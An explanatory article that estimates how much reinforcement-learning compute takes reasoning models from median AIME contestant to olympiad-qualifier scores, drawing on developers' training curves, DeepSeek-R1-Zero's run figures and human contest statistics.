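# How much reinforcement-learning compute takes reasoning models from student to olympiad level

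## How a width is measured, and which scores count as student and olympiad level

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers train them in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, producing the base model. During reinforcement learning (RL), the base model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit RL because a program can easily check the answers, either by comparing a final number with the known one or by running code against test cases.

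With RL, models have passed through most of the range of human contest results. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), which introduces a set of research-level mathematics problems, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 99.5% of the questions on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with a Python interpreter, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini with Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It is still unclear how much more RL compute a model needs to get from a competent student's scores to an olympiad contestant's. The natural unit for that increase is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten, because scores tend to rise by roughly equal amounts each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. The answer depends a good deal on which scores count as student and olympiad level.

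### Counting computation

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that pretraining OpenAI's reasoning models took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. RL compute includes both generating the model's attempts and updating the model based on them.

Developers often report GPU-hours instead of FLOP. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, and converting it to FLOP requires the chip's top speed and the share of that speed the run achieves. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, working at 40% of it, performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. Outsiders usually have to guess that share. If the guess is wrong by a factor of two, the total is wrong by 0.3 orders of magnitude. The error cancels in the ratio of compute between two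 points in the same run, provided the chips and efficiency stay the same, which is one reason to prefer ratios to totals.

### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company trained its reasoning models, in enough detail to follow a single training step. In each step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of 512. Attempts at the same problem differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Each attempt can be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit DeepSeek doubled late in the training of its model R1-Zero.

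A program then checks each attempt by fixed rules, without grading the reasoning. In mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so the program can find it and compare it with the correct one. For code, the program uses a compiler and a set of test cases. The model also earns a format reward, which matters less, for putting its working and its answer in their assigned places.

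What counts next is how an attempt did compared with the other 15 at the same problem. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, turns the reward r_i of attempt i into an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of correct attempts more probable and those of wrong attempts less probable. If only one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect on the update. To keep the change small, the procedure caps the credit an attempt can get for becoming more probable than it was when the model wrote it, and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts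 from a reference copy of itself.

With this formula, when all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the accuracy reward. Problems far below or far above the model's level therefore use up RL compute without changing the model's score. A model cannot start learning in this way from a problem it never solves.

### Reading a width off a curve

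Take two test scores, a lower anchor that stands for a competent student and an upper anchor that stands for an olympiad-level contestant. Let C_low be the compute at which the model reaches the lower anchor and C_high the compute at which it reaches the upper one. The width is

W = log10(C_high / C_low)

A thousandfold increase in compute between the anchors gives W = 3. Because W depends only on a ratio, the units of compute don't matter, and a width can be read from a chart whose compute axis has no numbers, as long as the spacing of a factor of ten is visible. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, has this kind of axis.

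The ratio is meaningful only if the model uses the same amount of test-time compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, at both ends. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. The 19-point gain required no further training of o1 itself, so mixing the three settings in one chart would wrongly attribute gains from test-time compute to RL.

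The simplest way to get a width is to assume a log-linear law, in which each tenfold rise in compute adds the same number of percentage points. If that number is b, then

W = (s_high − s_low) / b

where s_high and s_low are the anchor scores. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis such a law looks like a straight line, and the eye easily takes it for steady progress at a steady price. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns against this reading: every further step of the same height costs ten times as much as the step before.

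No test score can follow a straight line forever, because it has to stay between 0 and 100%. Ord presumes that the straight stretch in OpenAI's chart is the middle of a longer S-curve, and Forethought finds the same pattern when a model simply tries a problem again and again: nearly straight from about 20% to about 80%, bent at both ends. The log-sigmoid law describes the whole S. It is easiest to handle through log-odds. The odds of a score s are the share solved divided by the share not solved, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

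L(s) = ln( s / (1 − s) )

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39, 20% has −1.39 and 90% has 2.20. On the standard S-curve the log-odds rise by a constant amount k with each factor of ten in compute, so

W = (L(s_high) − L(s_low)) / k

An invented model makes the difference visible. Say it scores 35% after a certain amount of RL and 65% after 100 times as much.

- Straight line: 30 points over two orders of magnitude is 15 points per tenfold. From 20% to 80% is 60 points, so W = 60 / 15 = 4.0.
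- S-curve: L(0.65) − L(0.35) = 1.238 over two orders, so k = 0.619. From 20% to 80% the log-odds rise by 2.773, so W = 2.773 / 0.619 = 4.5.

One reading of the same two measurements gives a factor of 10,000, and the other gives a factor of about 30,000. The two readings are identical between 35% and 65% and differ only outside that range, where there are no data.

The S-curve also has a ceiling, the score at which it levels off, which the calculation above set at 100%. If the ceiling is lower, every score must be divided by it before taking log-odds. The same two measurements then give W = 4.7 for a ceiling of 90% and W = 5.9 for a ceiling of 82%. With a ceiling of 80% or less, the model never crosses the upper anchor. The two measurements, at 35% and 65%, are not enough to determine which ceiling is right, so a width is much more trustworthy when the data reach the upper anchor than when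 it is extrapolated from the slope in the middle of the curve.

Slopes measured near the bottom of a curve are worse guides to the rest of it. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) tested language models of up to 175 billion parameters on competition problems and found accuracies between 3.0% and 6.9%. They extended the log-linear trend in model size and concluded that 40% accuracy would take about 10³⁵ parameters. Three years later OpenAI reported 60.3% for GPT-4o and 94.8% for o1 on MATH. Much of that improvement came from better training, which a trend in model size could not capture. But the slope was also misleading because an S-curve is almost flat near the floor.

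Widths are also noisy because each AIME paper has only 15 problems, and the two papers in a year have 30 between them. One problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points, which is equivalent to 0.2 of an order of magnitude if scores rise 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. Averaging over many attempts removes the noise from the model's sampling, but not the noise from the examiners' choice of problems. Differences of a few tenths of an order of magnitude between widths therefore mean little.

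### What human contestants score on AIME

AIME is the test that developers most often plot against RL compute, so its human scores matter most. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises it, gives contestants three hours to answer 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and each correct answer earns one point.

Students must do well on another contest to qualify for AIME, usually the American Mathematics Competitions (the AMC 10 or the harder AMC 12), though a separate proof contest offers another route. The MAA invites at least the top 2.5% of AMC 10 entrants and at least the top 5% of AMC 12 entrants. Recent cutoffs have been looser, closer to one in seven on the AMC 12. The median AIME entrant is still far better at mathematics than the median pupil, and better than most pupils who take the AMC.

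These selected students find the exam hard. The median score on each of the 26 papers from 2014 to 2026 was 4, 5 or 6 out of 15, and the middle value of those medians is 5. The median rose from 5 on both 2024 papers to 6 on all four papers in 2025 and 2026. This rise may not be entirely real. In August 2026 the MAA announced that it would move the exam to official testing centres to protect its integrity.

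The full score distribution is available only from older data. MAA's *10 AIME Scores* tabulates the scores of 6,528 entrants in 2010, with a mean of 4.9. Just under half scored at least 5, and 6% scored 0. About 10% scored at least 10, 3.2% at least 12, and 1.5% at least 13. Five students had perfect scores.

The next level is the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and its entry requirements show what an olympiad qualifier scores on AIME. MAA's *2025 USAMO and USAJMO Thresholds Now Available* (2025) gives that year's formula, in which a student's index is the AMC 12 score, out of 150, plus ten times the AIME score. Every student above the cutoff gets an invitation. The cutoff depends on which version of each exam the student took, so every year has four. Areteem, a company that sells contest preparation, lists them from 2020 on in *USAMO and USAJMO Qualification Cutoffs*. Subtracting an assumed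 AMC 12 score from the cutoff and dividing by ten gives the AIME score a borderline student needed.

| Year | Median AIME score | USAMO cutoffs, lowest to highest | AIME score needed with 120 on the AMC 12 | AIME score needed with 135 on the AMC 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 233.5 to 235 | 12 | 10 |
| 2021 | 5 | 229.5 to 238 | 11 to 12 | 10 to 11 |
| 2022 | 4 | 203 to 227.5 | 9 to 11 | 7 to 10 |
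| 2023 | 4 | 214.5 to 227 | 10 to 11 | 8 to 10 |
| 2024 | 5 | 220 to 248 | 10 to 13 | 9 to 12 |
| 2025 | 6 | 237 to 251.5 | 12 to 14 | 11 to 12 |

So a borderline qualifier solves between 7 and 14 problems, usually 10 to 12, depending on the year, the paper and the AMC score. A student with 13 qualifies under nearly every cutoff in the table. For 2026 the MAA doubled the weight of AIME in the index and released no cutoffs, but it reported that it invited about the top 11% of AIME participants, approximately 600 students, to the USAMO and its junior counterpart (MAA, *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined*, 2026).

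A qualifying score on AIME is not the same as olympiad ability. OpenAI wrote that 13.9 points placed o1 among the top 500 students in the country and above the USAMO cutoff, which is the score a student needs to enter the olympiad. That result came from choosing among 1,000 attempts; with one attempt per problem, the model averaged 11.1. The MAA describes the USAMO as six problems over two days and nine hours, with a written proof for each. An AIME contestant can spot a pattern, trust it and write down the right integer, but doing that in a proof earns little. The gap between the exams is visible in the qualifiers' scores, since the MAA gives an honourable mention to any contestant who reaches 14 points, the equivalent of two complete proofs out of six.

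AIME also has a maximum score of 15. An IMO gold medallist and a good USAMO qualifier may both solve 14 problems, in which case their scores don't show the difference in their ability.

### Other yardsticks: MATH, Codeforces and the IMO

The MATH benchmark has the same weakness at the top of its scale, but more severely. Its 12,500 problems come from contests including the AMC and AIME and are graded into five levels of difficulty, with AIME problems at level 5. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen problems to six university students, who had one hour and no calculator. A student who dislikes mathematics solved 8, one who neither likes nor dislikes it solved 13, and two who like it solved 14 and 15. A student who had attended the USAMO several times and a three-time IMO gold medallist each solved 18, and the medallist missed the other two through arithmetic slips.

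These scores are the most direct evidence for a "student" anchor outside math contests. They suggest about 65% to 75% for a university student without contest training and 90% for an olympiad contestant. But the sample is small, with only six people and 20 problems. At a true rate of 90%, chance alone would typically move a score on 20 problems by about 7 percentage points either way. Since the gold medallist and the USAMO contestant tied, the top of the MATH scale reflects care with arithmetic under time pressure more than mathematical depth.

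Programming has a better scale. Codeforces is a website that holds frequent programming contests and gives each participant a rating. As *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains, the ratings work much like the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two ratings fixes the chance that one competitor finishes ahead of the other. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, write that chance in the standard form, so that competitor A finishes ahead of B with probability

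1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A competitor rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of finishing ahead. Problems also have ratings. A competitor rated 1,900 has an even chance of solving a 1,900-rated problem they haven't seen before.

The rating scale has no maximum and is already in log-odds. If the same formula applies to a competitor facing a problem, a rating that rises by a fixed number of points per tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to a solve rate that rises along an S-curve. We can therefore divide the gap in ratings by the slope without correcting for the way solve rates flatten near 0% and 100%.

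Codeforces ratings are safer to compare than percentiles, because a percentile depends on which people are counted. *CodeElo* (Quan et al.) used public user ratings from November 2024 and put the 50th percentile at 1,073, the 90th at 1,603 and the 99th at 2,157. A Codeforces user, 123gjweq2, counted only the 89,352 people who had competed in the previous six months and had entered at least six contests. In that group the median is 1,143, and a rating of 1,900 is at the 94th percentile, compared with about the 97th in the *CodeElo* table. The sources differ more at low ratings. OpenAI placed GPT-4o's rating of 808 in the 11th percentile of human competitors, while the same rating is at about the 31st in the *CodeElo* table.

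On either count the median is about 1,100, and the top 1% begins between 2,150 and 2,400. Treating the top 1% as olympiad level is a judgement, since Codeforces ratings don't define an olympiad level. The gap between the 50th and 99th percentiles in *CodeElo* is 1,084 points, which multiplies the odds of solving a given problem by about 500. Going from 20% to 80% on AIME multiplies the odds by only 16. The two factors are not quite comparable, because an AIME score averages over easy and hard problems and so moves less than the odds on any one of them. Still, the human range looks much wider on Codeforces than on AIME, whose entrants have already had to qualify.

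The IMO is at the far end of the range. Countries send small national teams (six students, in the American case) to solve six proof problems, each worth seven points. *IMO medal boundaries* quotes the rule that about half of the contestants receive a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. Gold therefore goes to roughly the top twelfth, and the bronze cutoff is close to the median score. Ties can shift these proportions. For example, the table in the IMO's *Results* shows 72 golds among 630 contestants in 2025, or 11%.

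The jury fits the medal cutoffs to the scores, so they move with the difficulty of the paper. Gold required 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, when Gemini's score of 35 exactly met the cutoff. For 2026, the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives cutoffs of 29 for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. One British contestant won gold that year with four complete solutions and one point on a fifth problem, and another won bronze with three complete solutions and one point. The IMO scale has no student anchor, because someone at the AIME median would probably score close to zero. The IMO can therefore mark the upper end of the human range but cannot give a width by itself.

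### Two AIME bands

Ord measures the width from 20% to 80% on AIME. This band covers the part of the curve where a straight line fits best, and it allows comparison across models and benchmarks. A score of 20% is 3 problems, and about a quarter of entrants did worse than that in 2010. A score of 80% is 12 problems, which put a student in the top 3.2% that year and has been around or above the usual USAMO borderline since. The ends of the band were not chosen to match these human levels.

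The human band is based instead on contestants' scores. It runs from 5 problems (33%), the long-run score of the median entrant, to 13 (87%), the score of a strong olympiad qualifier. If a "competent student" is someone good at school mathematics who never qualified for AIME, 33% is too high and the published band's 20% may be closer. No one gives AIME to many such students, so there isn't enough data to settle this.

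The invented model above illustrates how moving an anchor affects W. The model gains 15 points per tenfold increase in compute on the straight-line reading and has k = 0.619 on the S-curve.

| Problems solved, lower to upper anchor | Who the anchors stand for | W, straight line | W, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 12 | Published band, 20% to 80% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 to 13 | Human band, 33% to 87% | 3.6 | 4.1 |
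| 4 to 13 | Median entrant of 2022 or 2023 to strong qualifier | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 to 13 | Median entrant of 2025 or 2026 to strong qualifier | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 to 10 | Median entrant to the top tenth of 2010 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 to 14 | Median entrant to a near-perfect paper | 4.0 | 5.4 |

The choice between the two bands matters little. Whatever the slope, the human band is about a tenth narrower than the published one on both the straight line and the S-curve, as long as the ceiling is at 100%. The width is more sensitive to the upper anchor. Lowering the anchor from 13 problems to 10, which is still enough for the olympiad in some years, removes well over one order of magnitude of compute from the width. Raising it from 13 to 14 adds 0.4 orders of magnitude on the straight line and 1.2 on the S-curve. At a perfect 15, the S-curve gives no finite width.

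## Charts published by developers: o1, o3 and Muse Spark

The first chart detailed enough for an estimate of the width appeared in OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1. One of the chart's two panels plots o1's pass@1 on AIME, the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, against training compute, and the other plots it against test-time compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers.

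### The o1 training panel

Ord reads the training panel as a climb from about 33% to about 66% over an almost exactly 100-fold increase in compute. He inferred that factor from the spacing of the unlabelled axis. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a revised version of the essay from November 2025, reproduces a later copy of the chart in which OpenAI marked relative compute on the axis, and the marks confirm the factor.

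The two scores happen to match human levels: 33% is the long-run median among AIME entrants, and 66%, about 10 problems, was a top-tenth score in 2010. So a hundredfold increase in compute took o1 from one level to the other, and this much requires no curve fitting. The panel doesn't reach 20%, 80% or the 13 problems of a strong olympiad qualifier, so any width that uses those scores is an extrapolation. For the band from 20% to 80%:

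- Straight line: 33 points over two orders is 16.5 points per tenfold, and 60 / 16.5 = 3.6 orders of magnitude.
- Log-odds: the score rises from −0.71 to 0.66, or 0.686 per tenfold, and 2.773 / 0.686 = 4.0.

The panel tops out at about 66%, but OpenAI gives o1's score on the 2024 AIME as 74% with a single attempt. The 74% comes from o1's maximum test-time setting, so the panel may show a lower setting, or training may have continued past the panel's last point. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, the 8-point gap corresponds to roughly three times as much compute. The slope is still usable if every point in the panel used the same setting.

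### The o3 launch chart and the 10,000x rule

OpenAI showed a longer curve in its April 2025 livestream launching o3, its next major reasoning model. The chart covers three orders of magnitude of training compute for o1 and one more for o3. Ord reads the score as rising from about 26% to about 88% over the full range, on a different version of AIME from the one in the first chart.

- Straight line: 62 points over four orders is 15.5 points per tenfold, and 60 / 15.5 = 3.9.
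- Log-odds: the score rises from −1.05 to 1.99, or 0.760 per tenfold, and 2.773 / 0.760 = 3.7.

Ord's rule of thumb for both charts is that going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, a width of 4.0 orders of magnitude. The four calculations give factors of about 4,000 to 11,000, so the rule is a reasonable, if slightly high, rounding. The same slopes also give a width for the human band, which runs from 5 problems to 13.

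| Reading | Points per tenfold | 20% to 80%, straight line | 20% to 80%, log-odds | Human band, straight line | Human band, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 panel: 33% to 66% over 100x | 16.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| o1 and o3: 26% to 88% over 10,000x | 15.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Rule of thumb: 20% to 80% over 10,000x | 15.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

The o3 launch chart is the better guide to the human band because it covers slightly more than the whole band, starting below 33% and ending just above 87%. If scores keep rising with compute, the band's width on that chart must be less than 4 orders of magnitude. It is probably more than 2, since o1 needed two orders of magnitude to get from 33% to 66% in the earlier panel. Both fits put it at 3.4, a factor of about 2,500. The chart also shows that the curve doesn't level off below 88%, which the o1 panel alone could not show.

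These figures depend on scores that Ord read off a picture. If the score at each end of each curve could be wrong by two points, the straight-line width from 20% to 80% could be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.1 on the o1 panel and from 3.6 to 4.1 on the launch chart. The launch chart's range is narrower because its curve covers a larger rise in score, so the same error has less effect. Neither range includes the error from the small number of AIME problems.

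### Which compute the axis shows

According to the research group Epoch AI, the OpenAI presenters said nothing about the launch chart beyond what was visible on it. The axis could in principle show total training compute, including pretraining, in which case the range shown would not reflect reinforcement-learning compute alone.

Epoch AI thinks the axis is unlikely to show total compute, for two reasons. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scores around 25% on AIME. AIME was hard even for the best models until late 2024, so a model with that little total compute would probably have failed almost every problem. A total-compute axis would also imply that OpenAI trained a series of o1 models on top of pretraining that was far from finished, which would be strange.

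Both arguments are convincing, and OpenAI's description fits them. Its launch post (OpenAI, 2025) described scaling up RL as it had earlier scaled up its GPT models, and adding an order of magnitude of training compute. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that AI companies were generally spending little on RL compared with pretraining. If that was true of o3, a tenfold increase in its RL compute would have barely changed its position on an axis showing total compute.

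What OpenAI counts as RL compute is less clear. Epoch AI points out that developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions before RL, which makes the boundary of "reasoning training" vague, and that outsiders don't know how OpenAI does its accounting. Including a fixed amount of fine-tuning compute would make the curve look steeper than it is. If that amount equaled the RL compute behind the first point, the first point would sit at twice its true RL compute and the last would hardly move, so four orders of magnitude on the axis would be 4.3 orders of RL compute. Leaving out failed experiments matters less, unless their compute grew faster or slower than the main run's.

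### One run or several

The points in the o1 panel could be checkpoints (copies of one model saved during a single run) or the end points of separate runs. If they are checkpoints, the distance between two points shows how much extra training the same model needed. With separate runs, OpenAI could have chosen better settings for each budget, and the slope would partly reflect those choices.

The little available evidence favours checkpoints over a series of runs. Dan Roberts, a researcher at OpenAI, presented the panel in a talk in May 2025. In the Chinese transcript in Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), he describes the panel as showing performance rising while the company trains the model, something familiar to everyone who trains AI models. The remark is loose and translated, and it would also fit a series of runs.

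OpenAI's o1 curve is roughly straight on a log scale, which is some reason to suspect that the company refreshed the data or adjusted the method during training, though an unusually stable run might look the same. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes the usual RL run as a quick rise followed by slow saturation, often with about 80% of the gain in the first few steps. A log-linear climb is also front-loaded, but less so. In the o1 panel, which spans two orders of magnitude, the first tenth of the compute brings half of the gain.

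The launch chart joins results from two models, o1 and o3, which differ in more than RL compute. OpenAI wrote that it had added "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". If the o3 points come from a model that thinks for much longer, part of their height is due to test-time compute. OpenAI also trained o3 to use tools such as web search and image analysis. Tools can matter a great deal on AIME. With them, o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 exams, and OpenAI warned against comparing such results with those of models without tools.

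*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that a later version of o3 also had newer training data than an earlier one. It describes how o3 learned during RL to write a slow but simple program and check the fast program's answers against it. Unlike the newer data, this technique is a product of RL compute. Epoch AI allows that innovations in data or algorithms may account for most of the progress in reasoning models so far. To the extent that they do, performance rises less steeply with compute alone, and the true width is larger.

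Ord offers a partial check on the effect of longer thinking. OpenAI's graph of performance against tokens shows o3 matching o1 with about a third as many tokens. In the test-time panel of the o1 chart, scores rise about 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a threefold saving is equivalent to about 14 points, close to the 15 that the 10,000x rule predicts for another tenfold increase in RL compute. The rise in the last stretch of the launch chart therefore seems about right even at equal answer length, although the check can't separate the effect of RL compute from that of better data.

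Ord finds the same threefold saving between o3 and its successor GPT-5 on two other benchmarks, and considers this consistent with another tenfold increase in RL compute. This adds little support for the pattern, because the tenfold increase is itself a guess based on it.

### Objections to the slope

Several objections raised in the long online discussion of Ord's essay bear on the width. Ord links the shallow slope to the small amount of information in RL's training signal, less than a ten-thousandth as much per FLOP as in pretraining. In the most technical objection, critics pointed out that a constant handicap cannot change a slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same score, the whole curve would move four orders of magnitude to the right on a logarithmic axis, and the distance along that axis between any two scores would stay the same. The handicap would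 have to grow during training to widen that distance.

There is a plausible reason why it grows. The model usually gets one reward per attempt, however long the attempt is, and attempts tend to lengthen as RL proceeds. In DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero they lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Each step then costs more than the one before, and the total compute after n steps grows as n². A hundredfold increase in compute buys only ten times as many steps. More generally, if length grows as n^k, compute grows as n^(k+1), and

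W in compute = (k + 1) × W in steps

With k = 1, the 3.4 orders of magnitude in the launch chart would correspond to only 1.7 orders of magnitude in training steps. This is a hypothesis about o1, because OpenAI hasn't published the lengths of its attempts during training. It suggests that a developer could narrow the width by keeping answers short during RL.

Another objection concerns data. Multiplying RL compute was cheap because it started from such a low base, but collecting suitable problems was expensive. A model trained on too few problems overfits to them, and its gains on AIME fall behind. The slope might improve once a company spends heavily on both compute and problems. This is a reasonable forecast, and it limits how far the 10,000x rule should be extrapolated. But the launch chart shows no slowdown across four orders of magnitude of compute, so OpenAI either had enough problems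 or kept adding new ones.

Some critics also thought that Ord's comparison with test-time compute understated the value of RL, because a model may stop improving at a certain score however long it thinks, and RL can raise that score. Ord would partly agree, since the essay attributes most of the gain in early reasoning models to the longer chains of thought that RL made useful. The scores in the o1 panel include whatever the model gained from longer answers, so the width of 3.4 orders of magnitude is the increase in RL compute needed when RL also lengthens the answers. The width could well be larger at a fixed answer length.

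All of this evidence comes from one company, which is the most serious objection to it. Ord replies that other leading developers' models perform about as well as OpenAI's, which suggests that none of these developers has a notably better slope. This is weak support, because two companies can reach the same score with different slopes if one starts from a better base model or spends more. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports experiments on 54 models from one open family, in which the larger models generally used RL compute more efficiently. The slope therefore probably varies with the base model, and o1's may not be typical.

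### Developers' curves from 2026

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) plots the model's results against RL training steps. On the training problems, both pass@1 and pass@16 (the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts) grow log-linearly. Accuracy also rises smoothly on tasks the model never saw in training.

Muse Spark's pass@16 rose along with its pass@1, so RL brought new problems within reach of 16 attempts. If the model had only become more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally, pass@16 would hardly have moved. But the model was training on these problems, so some of the improvement may be memorization. The held-out curve shows that the learning carries over to new tasks, but not how much of the pass@16 gain does.

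Meta's plots support the log-linear shape with data from a second company. They don't give a width, because we don't know which scores on the vertical axis correspond to the two anchors. No one has tested a group of students and olympiad contestants on Meta's training problems or its held-out tasks.

The horizontal axis also makes compute hard to compare, because it shows training steps. A ratio of steps equals a ratio of compute only if every step uses the same amount of compute, and Muse Spark's answers changed in length during training. Meta subtracts a penalty for thinking time from the reward. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with significantly fewer tokens. After that, its answers grew longer again and its scores rose further.

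No single exponent k describes such a history, because shorter attempts reduce the compute needed for a training step, so compute per step would have risen, fallen and risen again. The middle phase is also hard to see on a chart of scores alone, since a model that halves the length of its answers while keeping its score has improved without any change in its pass@1 curve.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), published in June, charts a model's scores during RL on the 2025 AIME, which allows a comparison with humans, and on a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. The company describes the gains as log-linear over many thousands of steps. RL began from a model that had not been trained on any reasoning traces, and the finished model scores 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, well above a strong qualifier's 13 out of 15 problems. If the early scores were low enough, the curve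 crosses the entire human band.

But Microsoft AI joined this curve together from several runs and several versions of the base model, using a procedure it calls self-distillation. When a run collapsed or a better base model became available, the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on around a million successful solutions from earlier RL, then resumed RL from there. This carries over most of the progress, but a better base model can also raise the score without additional RL, and the curve includes any such gain.

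The compute used per step changed even more than in Meta's case. Microsoft AI first limited attempts to 8,000 tokens, because the weak early model rarely needed more, and then doubled the limit in stages to 128,000. If the average attempt had lengthened as much as the limit, a late step would have used 16 times as much compute as an early one, or 1.2 orders of magnitude more. The early and late scores also come from models that were allowed very different numbers of tokens for reasoning.

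The step count leaves out the compute used on discarded attempts, which don't contribute to any update. For each problem, the model first makes 16 attempts, and the system drops the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of them succeed. Only the remaining problems get the full 128 attempts, and a further filter removes those with success rates outside 10% to 80%. Turning the curve into a width would require the number of discarded attempts, the average length at each stage, and some way to subtract the effect of the new base models.

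The LiveCodeBench half of Microsoft AI's chart is still useful because it extends the log-linear pattern to programming. Ord knew of no RL training curve from OpenAI for any test other than AIME, and OpenAI's Codeforces ratings for o1 and o3 are isolated points. Converting the LiveCodeBench results into a width would require human scores on the same problems, as well as the missing compute figures.

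## Open reports of single training runs, from DeepSeek-R1-Zero onwards

OpenAI's curves have no absolute compute figures, and those from Meta and Microsoft AI are plotted against training steps. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek published a curve, the batch size, the number of steps and the GPU-hours used. Outsiders can therefore work out the run's compute and use it to check the 3.4 orders of magnitude from OpenAI's launch chart.

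### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because it hypothesized that human ways of solving problems would limit what the model tried. R1-Zero's RL compute therefore covers all of its reasoning training, so the accounting question about o1 doesn't apply to it.

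The training set had about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Only about a third were mathematical, so a run on mathematics alone might have reached the same AIME scores with less compute. That would shift the whole curve towards less compute without changing the width.

The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from 2.3 to 11.7 problems out of 15. The model started well below the median contestant, who solved 5 problems on each of the two 2024 papers, and finished around the usual qualifying borderline for the USA Mathematical Olympiad.

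With majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, R1-Zero scored 86.7%. This equals 13 problems out of 15, the upper anchor of the human band. But voting multiplies test-time compute, so the band's width should be estimated from the score without voting, which was about one problem below that anchor.

In a supplement, DeepSeek breaks down the model's progress on 500 MATH problems by difficulty. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. On level 4 it rose from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5, the hardest, from about 55% to 90%. RL multiplied the odds of success by 5 on level 4, by 7 on level 5 and by 19 on AIME.

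MATH can't be used to measure a width here because pretraining had already taken the model past the student anchor. Before any RL, the model solved roughly two thirds of the problems on the two hardest levels. On the full set, it probably already scored the 65% to 75% that Hendrycks and colleagues found for university students without contest training.

### From steps to FLOP

DeepSeek used 512 H800 processors for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which it prices at $202,000. If each processor averaged 30% of its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

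The other method is to count tokens. If N is the number of parameters the model uses per token and T is the number of tokens in all the attempts, then

C = c × N × T

where c is the number of operations per parameter and token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets c at 10, made up of 2 for writing the attempt, 2 for running it through the reference copy of the model and 6 for the update. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* uses 8 for this model. It doubles the cost of writing, because attention over long answers is expensive in DeepSeek's design, but counts only 4 for the update and nothing for the reference copy. The choice changes the result by 0.1 orders of magnitude.

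Answer length matters much more. Epoch AI put the average at about 4,000 tokens over the first 8,000 steps, and at about 8,000 tokens by the end. Both figures roughly fit a straight line in which answers start at 500 tokens and grow by one token per step. The average over 10,400 steps is then 5,700 tokens, which makes T 3.0 × 10¹⁰ and C about 10²² FLOP.

This is a tenth of the figure from GPU-hours. Unless the lengths are badly wrong, the processors ran at about 3% of their top speed instead of 30%. That is plausible because many processors may have had little to do while the longest attempts finished, although DeepSeek used a faster decoding method to shorten the wait. The model wrote its attempts in rounds of 8,192, enough for 16 steps, so the run had 650 rounds averaging 18 minutes each. A single attempt of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes at 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek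 serves the model to customers.

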